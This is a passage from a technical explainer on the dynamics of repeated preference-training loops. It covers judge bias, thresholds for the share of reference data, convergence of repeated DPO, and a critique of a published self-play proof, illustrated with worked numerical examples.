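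A small bias in the judge has little effect over five rounds but determines the outcome if the loop never stops. With a lead of 0.01 and a very large $K$, the odds of the lucky answer grow by about 1 per cent a round, so its probability would take about 220 rounds to rise from 10 per cent to 50 per cent.

To see what reference data changes, let $\gamma$ be its share of each round's training data. Zhao and colleagues measure the distance between two models as the largest difference in the probability that they give to any group of answers. The judge's selection can multiply this distance by at most $K$, and mixing in the same reference data multiplies it by $1-\gamma$. If

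$$K(1-\gamma) < 1, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \gamma > 1 - \frac{1}{K},$$

every round brings any two models closer together, so all starting points lead to the same policy. Reference data must make up more than half of the mix when $K$ is 2, and more than three-quarters when the judge picks from four answers.

Under this condition, small errors in the reward have small effects however long the loop runs. When $K$ is 2 and the reference share is 60 per cent, changing every reward by up to 0.1 shifts the probability of a trait by at most 10 percentage points.

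The condition is sufficient, but nobody has shown that it is necessary. Zhao and colleagues leave open what happens at smaller shares, and prove that when $K$ is infinite, any positive share can be enough. The interview example shows that a loop with $K$ at 2 can also settle well below the threshold. Suppose the first model supplies the reference data, with 10 per cent lucky answers, and the judge picks the lucky answer in 60 per cent of mixed pairs. If $p_t$ is the share of lucky answers in round $t$, then

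$$p_{t+1} = 0.1\,\gamma + (1-\gamma)\,(1.2\,p_t - 0.2\,p_t^2).$$

With a reference share of 10 per cent, the lucky answer settles at 55 per cent from any starting point. With a share of 60 per cent, which meets the condition, it settles at 11 per cent, barely above its level in the first model. In this case, the share that gives the proven protection also prevents almost everything the model might have learned from the loop, good or bad.

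These proofs assume a judge who can be biased but isn't hostile, and whose tastes stay fixed on average. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) describes tests on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures, in which attackers tampered with the choices. Real pictures pulled the model's output back towards the real mix, but a limited amount did not protect the loop. Wei and colleagues simulate users who come to like what the model produces, and find that preferences can drift while variety collapses. They give a method for setting the content and share of the reference data to steer the loop towards a chosen resting point, and tested it on image models and the small language model GPT-2.

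### A proof that repeated DPO converges

More reassuringly, Li, Zhang and colleagues claim in the appendix to their paper on self-play that repeated DPO, with the latest model as the reference, brings the policy closer to an optimal policy in every round. This optimal policy, $\pi^*\propto e^{r}$, gives every answer some probability and better answers more. If the judge prefers one of two answers 60 per cent of the time, $\pi^*$ gives that answer 60 per cent of the time. A loop that converged to this policy would keep producing varied answers.

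The proof doesn't establish that, because its last step relies on $\pi^*$ having the highest possible average reward. A small example contradicts both that premise and the claim. If two answers start at 50 per cent each and beta is 1, the first exact round raises the better answer to 60 per cent, which is exactly $\pi^*$. This policy still gives the worse answer 40 per cent of the time, so its average reward isn't the highest possible. The next two rounds raise the better answer to 69 and 77 per cent, and further rounds move it towards 100, so the policy doesn't stay at $\pi^*$.

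The argument does work if the optimum is the first model restricted to its top-rated answers, which is also the limit in Ferbach and colleagues' loop. Call this policy $\pi_{\mathrm{top}}$. For repeated DPO with a fixed reward, the distance to it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{top}}\,\|\,\pi_t) = -\log\big(\text{the share of top-rated answers in round } t\big).$$

The distance is 2.3 when top-rated answers make up 10 per cent of the output, 0.7 at 50 per cent and 0.01 at 99 per cent. It can shrink only as all other answers disappear, so the model converges by losing variety. If the judge rates one answer above all others, the stable optimum is a model that always gives that answer.

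The same appendix has a sound proof that, if beta is at least 1, each round of self-play fine-tuning cuts the KL divergence from the dataset to the model to at most $1-1/\beta$ of its previous value. The method's fixed target is a whole dataset, which preserves variety. The proof doesn't cover the much smaller beta that the method's designers mostly used.

Li, Zhang and colleagues' main theorem is about the average of the models from all rounds, and they acknowledge that developers use the last model. The difference matters most when preferences are cyclic, because the average over many rounds can be steady while the answer the models favour changes from round to round.

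### Exact updates, one prompt and a short list of answers

All of these theorems assume that each round reaches its exact optimum, with unlimited data and known preferences. Real rounds probably stop far short of that optimum. When the reference is the latest model, stopping short has the same effect as a larger beta, so the loop moves more slowly. It still collapses if the judge's preferences form a ranking, and it still doesn't settle if they are circular.

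The equations also treat each prompt separately. A real model uses the same weights for all prompts, so learning to answer one question briefly can make its answers to others briefer too. That could make the answers to many prompts cycle together. If they cycled out of step instead, a trait score averaged across prompts might look constant while the answers to each prompt kept changing.

The answer sets are either very small or so abstract that they don't represent similarity between answers. In real text, thousands of paraphrases have almost the same reward. If two paraphrases differ in reward by 0.01 and beta is 0.1, exact DPO with a moving reference needs about 23 rounds to increase the better one's probability tenfold relative to the other's. A strongly preferred trait could therefore spread to nearly all answers within a few rounds, while the wording stayed varied for much longer.

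Sampling a finite number of answers could also break a cycle that in theory continues forever. After round 6 of the example, detailed answers make up only 0.03 per cent of the output, so a batch of 1,000 answers would contain none about three times in four. The judge could not then prefer detailed answers to the brief ones that had taken over. The loop might stall on brief answers and appear to have settled.
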